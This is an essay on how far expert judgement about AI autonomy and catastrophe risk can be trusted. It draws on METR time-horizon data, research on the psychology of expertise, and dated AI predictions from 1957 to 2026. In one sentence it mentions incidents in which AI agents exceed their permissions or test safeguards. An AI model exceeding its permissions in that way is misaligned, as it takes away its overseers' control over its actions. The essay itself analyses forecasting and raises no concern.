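# How reliable is expert judgement about the near-term autonomy and risks of AI systems?

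## The disagreement and the terms it turns on

Experts disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do without human help, how fast that is changing, and how dangerous it is. Many practitioners, meaning people who have built or trained machine-learning systems for years, say the systems are less independent than people assume in public debate. They also say that scenarios in which machines match people at everything get too much attention. Other researchers, often with similar careers, expect the systems to quickly become more independent and think serious risks are near.

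Credentials do not predict which side an expert takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. No one has a track record of predicting human-level AI specifically.

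Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. Autonomy means how much an AI system does towards a goal without human help, including how long and difficult the tasks it completes are and which actions it may take. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The nonprofit evaluator METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not the length of time an agent can run by itself.

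Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Related terms set different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some surveys instead use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which in its strictest definition means machines that outperform people at every task. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best human experts.

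### The practitioner's argument

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made the practitioner's argument in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but that compared with an employee or an intern they "just don't work". He said they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly, and did not remember what a user had told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years.

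Patel asked Karpathy why he said ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered that it was an intuition, drawn from about 15 years of hearing predictions and seeing how they turned out. He had seen the field try to build agents too early before. Around 2013, researchers put their hopes in programs that learned to play Atari games. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks nobody should have attempted it before there were large language models to build on.

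Engineers who correct an agent's mistakes all day have good evidence about what agents can do today. They see the failures as well as the successes, while a company chooses which successes to demonstrate. The argument also holds that claims about strong AI are speculation because nobody has observed it, and that attention to it distracts from the systems people use. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the industry, go further in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that talk of approaching superintelligence is company hype, and that the phrase "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

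Another version relies on data instead of experience. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own work. For 1 September 2026, the projection gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks. The ratio is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different capability index, and METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Critics also told Naam that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Some gap is still to be expected, because METR describes its test tasks as much "cleaner" than real work.

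### The argument from trends

The opposing argument starts from how quickly the measurements change. It relies on trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured past trend without asking an expert to judge the particular case. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at around 210 days historically and around 135 days in 2025. A 210-day doubling multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 135-day doubling by about 6.5. An engineer who formed an opinion of agents a year ago therefore formed it on systems with a third, or perhaps a sixth, of the present range. On this view long familiarity can mislead, because most of the experience concerns systems that no longer represent the field. (Whether intuition built on older systems carries over to new ones depends on conditions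 that psychologists have studied in other professions.)

In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that were hard for the model. The raw results are easier to interpret. The model solved 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time.

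The argument also holds that AI now speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026 METR examined this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

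She calls the extrapolation naive, and it holds only if the feedback continues without meeting a bottleneck. The unit of measurement is also a problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon can therefore hide a change in how fast the underlying ability is improving.

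As of December 2026, each side can cite recent results. Agents have written a C compiler and other well-specified programs that would take a person weeks or months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Progress is weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

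### Four questions that people run together

Much of the debate moves between four questions without marking the change:

- **How autonomous are AI systems now?** Tests and records of real use can answer this, at least for particular kinds of work.
- **How autonomous will they be in one to three years?** This calls for a forecast, and nobody can check it until the time has passed.
- **How likely is serious harm?** The answer depends on autonomy, but also on who uses the systems, for what, and behind which safeguards.
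- **Which risks deserve attention?** Here values come in, along with the cost of preparing for something that may not happen.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if agents fail at most office work today, strong AI could be close unless progress is slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Low autonomy also does not mean low risk. The same report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society, and a criminal can use AI to write scam messages even if it has hardly any autonomy. People who agree on every probability can still differ over priorities if some of them mind a small chance of disaster more than others do.

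In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents did not work and spoke of a decade of gradual work. In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". So by his own later account he had been right about agents in October, but he had not foreseen that programming, his own field, would look different about two months later. He also places a "threshold of coherence" in that December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

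This does not refute the ten-year forecast, because Karpathy had in mind something like an employee, and a program that writes code well is much less than that. Willison (2025) noticed at the time that Karpathy defined "agent" differently from him. A day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Since their definitions differed, both could be right about the same software.

Experts can also overestimate progress. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but not much. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, on METR's central estimate.

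Sarma and colleagues describe a related confusion about what forecasters are predicting. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 "may both be correct".

### Kinds of expert

"Expert" covers people who have access to quite different information. Academic researchers know the methods and their history, and can usually criticise a company's product without risking their job, but most get access to a commercial model only when the public does. Their grants and reputations benefit when the field looks important, and sometimes when a well-known claim turns out to be wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this group may be biased, since people who are optimistic about a field's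 potential are more likely to work in it.

Applied engineers use released models on untidy code and real customers' requests. They see everyday failures better than anyone else, but only on one firm's problems and in the version of the model that firm uses. An engineer who sells AI products gains from enthusiasm about them, and one who makes a living writing code by hand has a reason to judge the agents harshly.

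Employees of the leading laboratories see models before release, along with internal records of how much work those models do. This gives them a large advantage in judging what will be possible next year. But they also receive salaries and often shares, whose value may rise with expectations of rapid progress, and secrecy stops outsiders from checking what they say.

Independent evaluators such as METR run many companies' models on the same tasks, which gives them the best basis for comparison, but they depend on the companies for access to anything unreleased. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were cuts, but readers have to take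 much of the reasoning on trust. Evaluators also have a stake, because their work matters more, and probably attracts more money, if autonomy looks dangerous.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They work from public information and from how often similar events have happened, and their standing depends on being right, whatever the answer is. But they earned their records mostly on short-term questions with clear answers, and that skill may not transfer to long-term questions. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

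### How to score a forecast

Even when we know what people stand to gain, we can tell whether they are right only if they commit to dates and probabilities and somebody compares these with what happened.

Many forecasts are medians. A person's median forecast is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the answer with half of the group on either side. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, which leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, which shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question.

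Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% chance take place. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone can achieve it by giving the average frequency every time and never telling one case from another. The Brier score captures both things. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

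Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In Cotra's January forecast, the 20th percentile was 15 hours, so she gave an 80% chance that the longest time horizon would exceed 15 hours at the end of 2026. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. If the true figure turns out to be above 40 hours, as she later came to expect, both events will have happened. The 80% forecast would then score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good, and the 20% forecast would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, far worse than answering 50%.

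Squaring the error also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average, while one who says 99% to sound decisive will average a worse score of about 0.20. Karpathy's "about a decade" cannot be scored, because he attached no probability to it and named no event precise enough to check. Cotra's forecast may be hard to score for a different reason, which is that METR's current tasks cannot reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

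## When experience produces reliable judgement

Most practitioners have long experience but no scored forecasting record that anyone could check. Karpathy openly relied on such experience when he called his ten-year estimate an intuition. For decades, psychologists have studied when experience makes professionals accurate and when it only makes them confident. Most of their cases come from medicine, firefighting, chess and politics, but the conditions they found are general enough to apply to AI.

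### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. They set out to write about their disagreement, but reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most points.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert learned from earlier cases, including the answer. This works under two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because good bets pay off over time,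 even though a good player loses many hands.

Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, imagined carrying it out and changed it if it seemed likely to fail. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By going through particular cases with the nurses, researchers identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Both commanders and nurses soon find out whether they were right, and the outcome is hard to misread.

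Clinical psychologists seldom have that advantage. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical rules. The forecasts covered outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later analysis of 136 such studies. The rules were often wrong, but they were more accurate than the clinicians in 63 studies and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

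Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients, already diagnosed by others, were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, giving each of the test's 11 scales the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases the formula almost always beat the clinician it imitated. It used only what the clinician already knew, but it always gave the same answer to the same profile.

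Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of experts as forecasters. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, their forecasts were about as accurate as giving all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules for extending the recent trend did better. In long-term political forecasts, the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

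Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor forecasts of Tetlock's experts to the environment. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and conclude that nobody can forecast large historical developments far ahead. That may be too strong as a general rule, because superforecasters have since done well on shorter-term political questions. But it does mean that more experience would not have helped Tetlock's experts much.

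### Good at one task, poor at the next

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) observed that researchers who doubted experts had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who admired experts had mostly studied fields whose subject matter is stable, such as physics. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when problems recurred, when they could break a problem into parts and when they got feedback.

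Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of his lists, because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may judge a firm's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), likewise report that superior performance in one field hardly transfers to others.

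Machine-learning engineering has features of both lists. It deals with things, engineers can break its problems into parts, and much of the work gives fast feedback. But the systems it studies keep changing, and its experts disagree. A forecast of autonomy also depends on what companies, customers and governments decide to do, so it is closer to intelligence analysis.

Experts often can't tell when a question falls outside the area where their judgement is good. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but his feeling of knowing each candidate did not weaken. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence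 can make people very sure. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

Even when people predict well, their confidence can be a poor guide to how much they outperform statistical methods. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of a film platform predicted their own later ratings better than recommender systems did. When they were most certain, their predictions were off by 0.48 stars on average, against 0.99 for a standard statistical method. But people feel surest about films they expect to love or hate, and the statistical methods rarely predict extreme ratings. Among equally extreme predictions, there was no sign that the more certain ones had a bigger advantage over the statistical methods, although the estimate was imprecise.

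### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that uncertainty about a technology first falls and then rises with people's distance from it. The people who produce knowledge about the technology are fairly uncertain, because they have seen how that knowledge came about. Committed users one step away are the least uncertain and form the trough. People who reject the technology or back a rival one are the most uncertain.

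MacKenzie's main case was the accuracy of nuclear missiles. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he interviewed about 140 technologists, officers and officials. Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted more money for bombers, doubted the missiles' accuracy and made an issue of it when he ran for president in 1964. The historical evidence is rich, but MacKenzie sketched the curve to summarise several pieces of research and did not plot it from measurements.

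*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post, objects that the trough also mixes closeness with politics, because people's doubts about missiles depended partly on things like which branch of the military they worked in. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found another problem among climate modellers. Many groups contribute to a climate model, so it is hard to say who produces the knowledge and who uses it. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at seeing what was wrong with their models.

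The trough fits the public debate about AI in the 2010s fairly well. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos traced how well-known scientists and entrepreneurs from other fields, whose knowledge of AI he considered questionable, shaped the idea of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. For his thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom. They worried that hype led people to expect or fear more than specialists could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding, so a specialist's public statements may sound more certain than the specialist is. Galanos warns against taking the trough at face value, because not everyone who works on AI is producing new knowledge about it.

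It fits today's leading laboratories less well. The same employees train the models, use them to write code and often own shares in the company, so they are both producers and committed users. Producers can also be the confident ones. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, gives two possible reasons. Researchers who had worked on neural networks through decades of scepticism had seen the sceptics proved wrong, so they tended to dismiss new doubts. Many had also worked on advertising or product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so they had never struggled to make a system safe enough for a hospital or a road. The essay's view that talk of imminent AGI had lost touch with reality now looks dated, because AI agents have since learned to do programming work that takes a person days or weeks. Its point that the last part of making a product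 reliable is difficult has held up better.

A deeper problem with using the trough to defend the practitioner is that MacKenzie's producers were unsure how well their technology worked. A practitioner who says that agents will not work independently for ten years doubts the technology but is also quite certain about the future. Nothing in the missile case suggests that producers are good at that kind of forecast.

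### The argument from experience, premise by premise

The argument that long experience in machine learning makes someone's forecasts of autonomy trustworthy goes roughly like this:

1. The practitioner has worked with machine-learning systems for many years.
2. In that time the practitioner has often made judgements like this one, and has soon found out whether they were right.
3. What was true of the earlier systems is still true of today's and will be true of the next ones.
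4. The practitioner's stated opinion comes from this learning.
5. Therefore the practitioner's forecast of autonomy deserves trust.

Engineers have years of experience judging, many times a day, whether a piece of code will run, but they seldom forecast autonomy several years ahead and then see the result. Karpathy has more relevant experience than most, because he had seen how earlier predictions and early agents turned out. Still, he had very little of this feedback compared with a nurse, and it took years to arrive.

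Whether the old regularities still hold depends on how fast and in what way the systems are changing, and the two sides disagree about that. What experts say may also not reflect what they have learned, since Galanos's specialists admitted to exaggerating.

Practitioners can avoid most of these difficulties by giving reasons. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgements, which come without an argument that others could inspect. If an engineer instead cites a measured failure rate and explains why it will fall slowly, others can check the figures and the explanation, so the engineer's years in the field matter much less. The same goes for researchers who feel that strong AI is close, because their intuition about it has had no more practice than anyone else's.

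### Four judgements and their feedback

Practitioners are better placed to make some judgements about AI than others, and the two conditions help to show which.

**Whether a training run will work.** An engineer who starts a small run can often see within minutes whether the model's error is falling, and may do this hundreds of times a year. Many warning signs are also fairly stable. A sudden rise in error, for example, often has a familiar cause, such as a badly chosen setting or damaged data. These conditions are close to the fire commander's. Intuition is less reliable for a laboratory's largest runs, which take weeks or months and cost so much that even senior researchers have seen only a few. It is also less reliable about what the finished model will be able to do, because a falling error does not directly show which tasks the model has learned.

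Engineers who work with AI agents also get frequent, fast feedback. An engineer may give an agent dozens of jobs in a week and see within minutes or hours whether the tests pass, though some faults show up much later. Someone who does this every day should be good at predicting whether today's agent will finish a familiar task.

Users who lack this practice have to go by averages. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out what that means for an AI that does well on some tasks and badly on others nearby. In the model, the AI has knowledge at scattered points along a line of tasks, and its error grows in the gaps between them. The density of the points is *λ*. A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, and the user breaks even when the error variance, a measure of how far off the answers tend to be, reaches *q*. The variance averages 1/(3*λ*) over all tasks, which gives:

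Average gain = 1 − 1/(3*λq*)

Users who can't tell where a task lies should rely on the AI if the average gain is positive. If *λ* is 1 and *q* is 2/3, the average gain is 0.5, but the user should still expect to lose on any task where the variance is above 2/3. So even if it's fair to say that "agents work" on average, that can be a poor guide to whether one will work on the next task. People learn where the gaps are with practice, at least until a new model moves them.

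Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Engineers who use agents can be misled in a milder way. If they decide that agents can't do a certain kind of work, they stop assigning it and don't notice when agents become able to do it. They also rarely see the same job done both with and without AI, which may help explain why experienced developers have misjudged how much AI tools changed their speed.

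People who predict next year's benchmark scores get exact feedback, but only after a year. Someone with fifteen years in the field has therefore had at most fifteen rounds of it, and fewer on any single benchmark, because researchers replace tests that have become too easy. A formula may do better than intuition here. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, plenty of similar cases, conditions that are unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete, and enough benefit to justify its cost. Benchmarks supply the reliable measure and often a run of earlier scores. It is harder to say whether conditions will stay the same, since AI may now be speeding up its own development. Despite knowing the field, AI experts have underestimated progress on some benchmarks, as have superforecasters.

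Experts get almost no feedback on their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. No catastrophe of the kind people fear has happened, so nobody has been able to learn which signs come before one. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 10%. The first would expect a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰), and the second a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Ten such years would then favour the first expert by only about 2.6 to 1, and by less if the danger comes mainly from later, more capable systems. Smaller incidents provide some feedback on parts of the problem, such as how often agents exceed their permissions or how well safeguards hold, but they do not show how often such failures would grow into a disaster. An engineer's feeling that catastrophe is far-fetched and a safety researcher's feeling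 that it is near are both untrained intuitions in Kahneman and Klein's sense. This is no reason to think the risk is low, but it does mean that estimates of the risk have to be judged by the arguments for them.

### Knowledge of failures, and how fast it ages

Practitioners can reply that this underrates what they know, because they have watched systems fail in hundreds of ways that never appear in demonstrations or published papers. Experts in other fields do have such knowledge and find it hard to put into words. The neonatal nurses used cues that no textbook contained. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2008) described everyday assumptions that most people in his field share but rarely write down, partly because they think everyone already knows them. Larrick and Feiler add that experts struggle to explain how they decide, so an engineer who can't say why an agent will fail may still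 be right.

This is a good reason to listen to practitioners about current systems. It also suggests asking them about specific incidents rather than for general opinions, which is how the researchers who studied the nurses looked for the cues. An engineer who describes the last twenty times an agent went wrong will probably tell an outsider more than one who says that agents are overrated. Still, a list of failures does not show how long each will last, as Karpathy found with coding agents.

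People who expect rapid progress answer that old experience in such a field is out of date. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reports interviews in which software engineers said the technology seemed to change faster than they could form stable ways of working with it, and that they found it hard to know whether what they learned today would still be useful tomorrow. Larrick and Feiler report that the highest levels of expertise usually take thousands of hours of practice, often around 10,000, though some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. If a new model replaces the old one after six months, somebody who uses it 40 hours a week has had only about 1,000 hours with it. Kahneman and Klein think most skills take far less training than chess mastery, so 1,000 hours may be enough to get to know one model well. But the engineer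 then has to find out how much of that knowledge applies to the next one.

Some of what practitioners learn surely stays useful as models change. Customers still describe their problems badly, old software still has undocumented parts, and a company still has to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Knowing these things helps in judging how soon firms will let agents work alone. Knowledge of what a model can't do goes out of date much faster. To find out how fast, practitioners could write down, before each new model comes out, how likely it is to repeat each of the old model's failures, and then check. Since new models appear every few months, a year or two of such notes would give them the feedback that their forecasts of autonomy have mostly lacked.

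## Dated predictions by named AI researchers, 1957 to 2026

Few practitioners have kept such notes, but some well-known researchers have published dated forecasts, and many of those dates have passed.

### Forecasts that came too early

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The best known is that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that people let it compete. The others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The address was joint work with Allen Newell and was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable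 Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's own chess program in 35 moves in 1960. A leading scientist had also praised a geometry program for finding a new proof about isosceles triangles, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because the answer depends on which critics and theories count.

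In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon told a philosopher who had asked for the source that he considered his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible if he meant to predict what computers would eventually do, but at least the chess prediction was badly wrong about the timing.

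The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists two more predictions from the same circle. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, reportedly expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The second quotation comes from a magazine article that Minsky maintained had misquoted him. But in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Dreyfus (1992) relates in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that by 1982 Minsky was telling a reporter that the problem was among the hardest science had ever taken on.

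These researchers built the systems, so ignorance does not explain their errors. A better explanation comes from early work on machine translation, which Dreyfus's 1965 report covers. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel recalled that many colleagues had felt a working system was close because they had solved so many problems so quickly. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. People who work on a system every day can measure their progress, but this tells them little about how much work remains.

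Forecasts about self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's programme, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he turned 16 in four and a half years. By 2020 driverless rides were available only in parts of Phoenix. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, followed up 20 forecasts that car and technology executives made around 2017, and found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

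That verdict depends on what "self-driving" means. Waymo, Google's sister company, carried paying passengers in five American cities in 2025 with nobody at the wheel, but its cars send requests to remote staff when the software has low confidence in what to do. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that cars stood waiting for answers and blocked junctions. A passenger might reasonably say that the executives were a few years early, but Brooks says they were wrong because they had promised a car that needs no human help.

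Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions omits this from its quotation. The Archive counts the forecast as false because the United States has more radiologists than before and still not enough. These facts show that the advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than radiologists do. Even if it does, hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for their other duties. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but he was also predicting what hospitals would do.

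### Sceptics who were overtaken

Dreyfus was the best-known sceptic of the early period. RAND hired him to assess Newell and Simon's work and then, according to Brey (2001), released his pessimistic report over their objections. In the report, written two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. He was right that the deadline would pass without a computer champion. But the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, noted with some pleasure that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while a paper of his was in press.

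Dreyfus put chess and go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", so he had not said that they could never play chess. They could not search every line of play, and he thought that judging a position required a human tolerance for leaving things vague until they mattered. He thought a second class was completely beyond them, including solving riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns, and translating ordinary language. He wrote that these would require an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only known prototype was the brain. Software on digital computers now does all of these things, and it beats the best human players at chess and go.

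Papert identified two mistakes that could lead to such errors. Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail, and he judged all computers by the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert also disliked the yes-or-no question of whether computers can play chess, since some can to some degree. The same complaint applies to arguments about whether agents "work".

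In 1992, Dreyfus wrote that his work since 1965 had been a repeatedly revised attempt to justify his intuition that AI built from explicit facts and rules would fail. His reading of Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein had convinced him of this. That approach did reach a dead end, and he welcomed the neural networks that were replacing it, which learn from examples. But he was wrong about the limits of digital computers, because neural networks run on them too. Someone who correctly sees why a current method will fail can still be wrong about the field, since researchers may switch methods.

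In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because nobody writes this down. By 2023 OpenAI's chatbot could answer that question correctly. One right answer does not refute LeCun's broader view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, and his public use of the example could have put it in the training data. But his specific prediction about what a neural network could learn was wrong, despite his decades of experience with them.

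### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has the longest dated record of any sceptical practitioner. He began studying machine learning in January 1976, taught robotics at MIT and founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

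Most of the predictions take one of three forms: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. As dates pass, Brooks marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing its original wording. The table gives a selection, with his verdicts from the January 2026 scorecard and from the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), posted that July.

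| Prediction of January 2018 | Date given | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Accurate: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Open: Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", but people help the cars |
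| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Accurate, called early: below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | Not before 2022, but 2026 was too optimistic |

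In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. In the July edition he settled seven predictions before their dates had passed, which left 19 open, none due before 2030. He settled the 50-city prediction early because Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need five times as many cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

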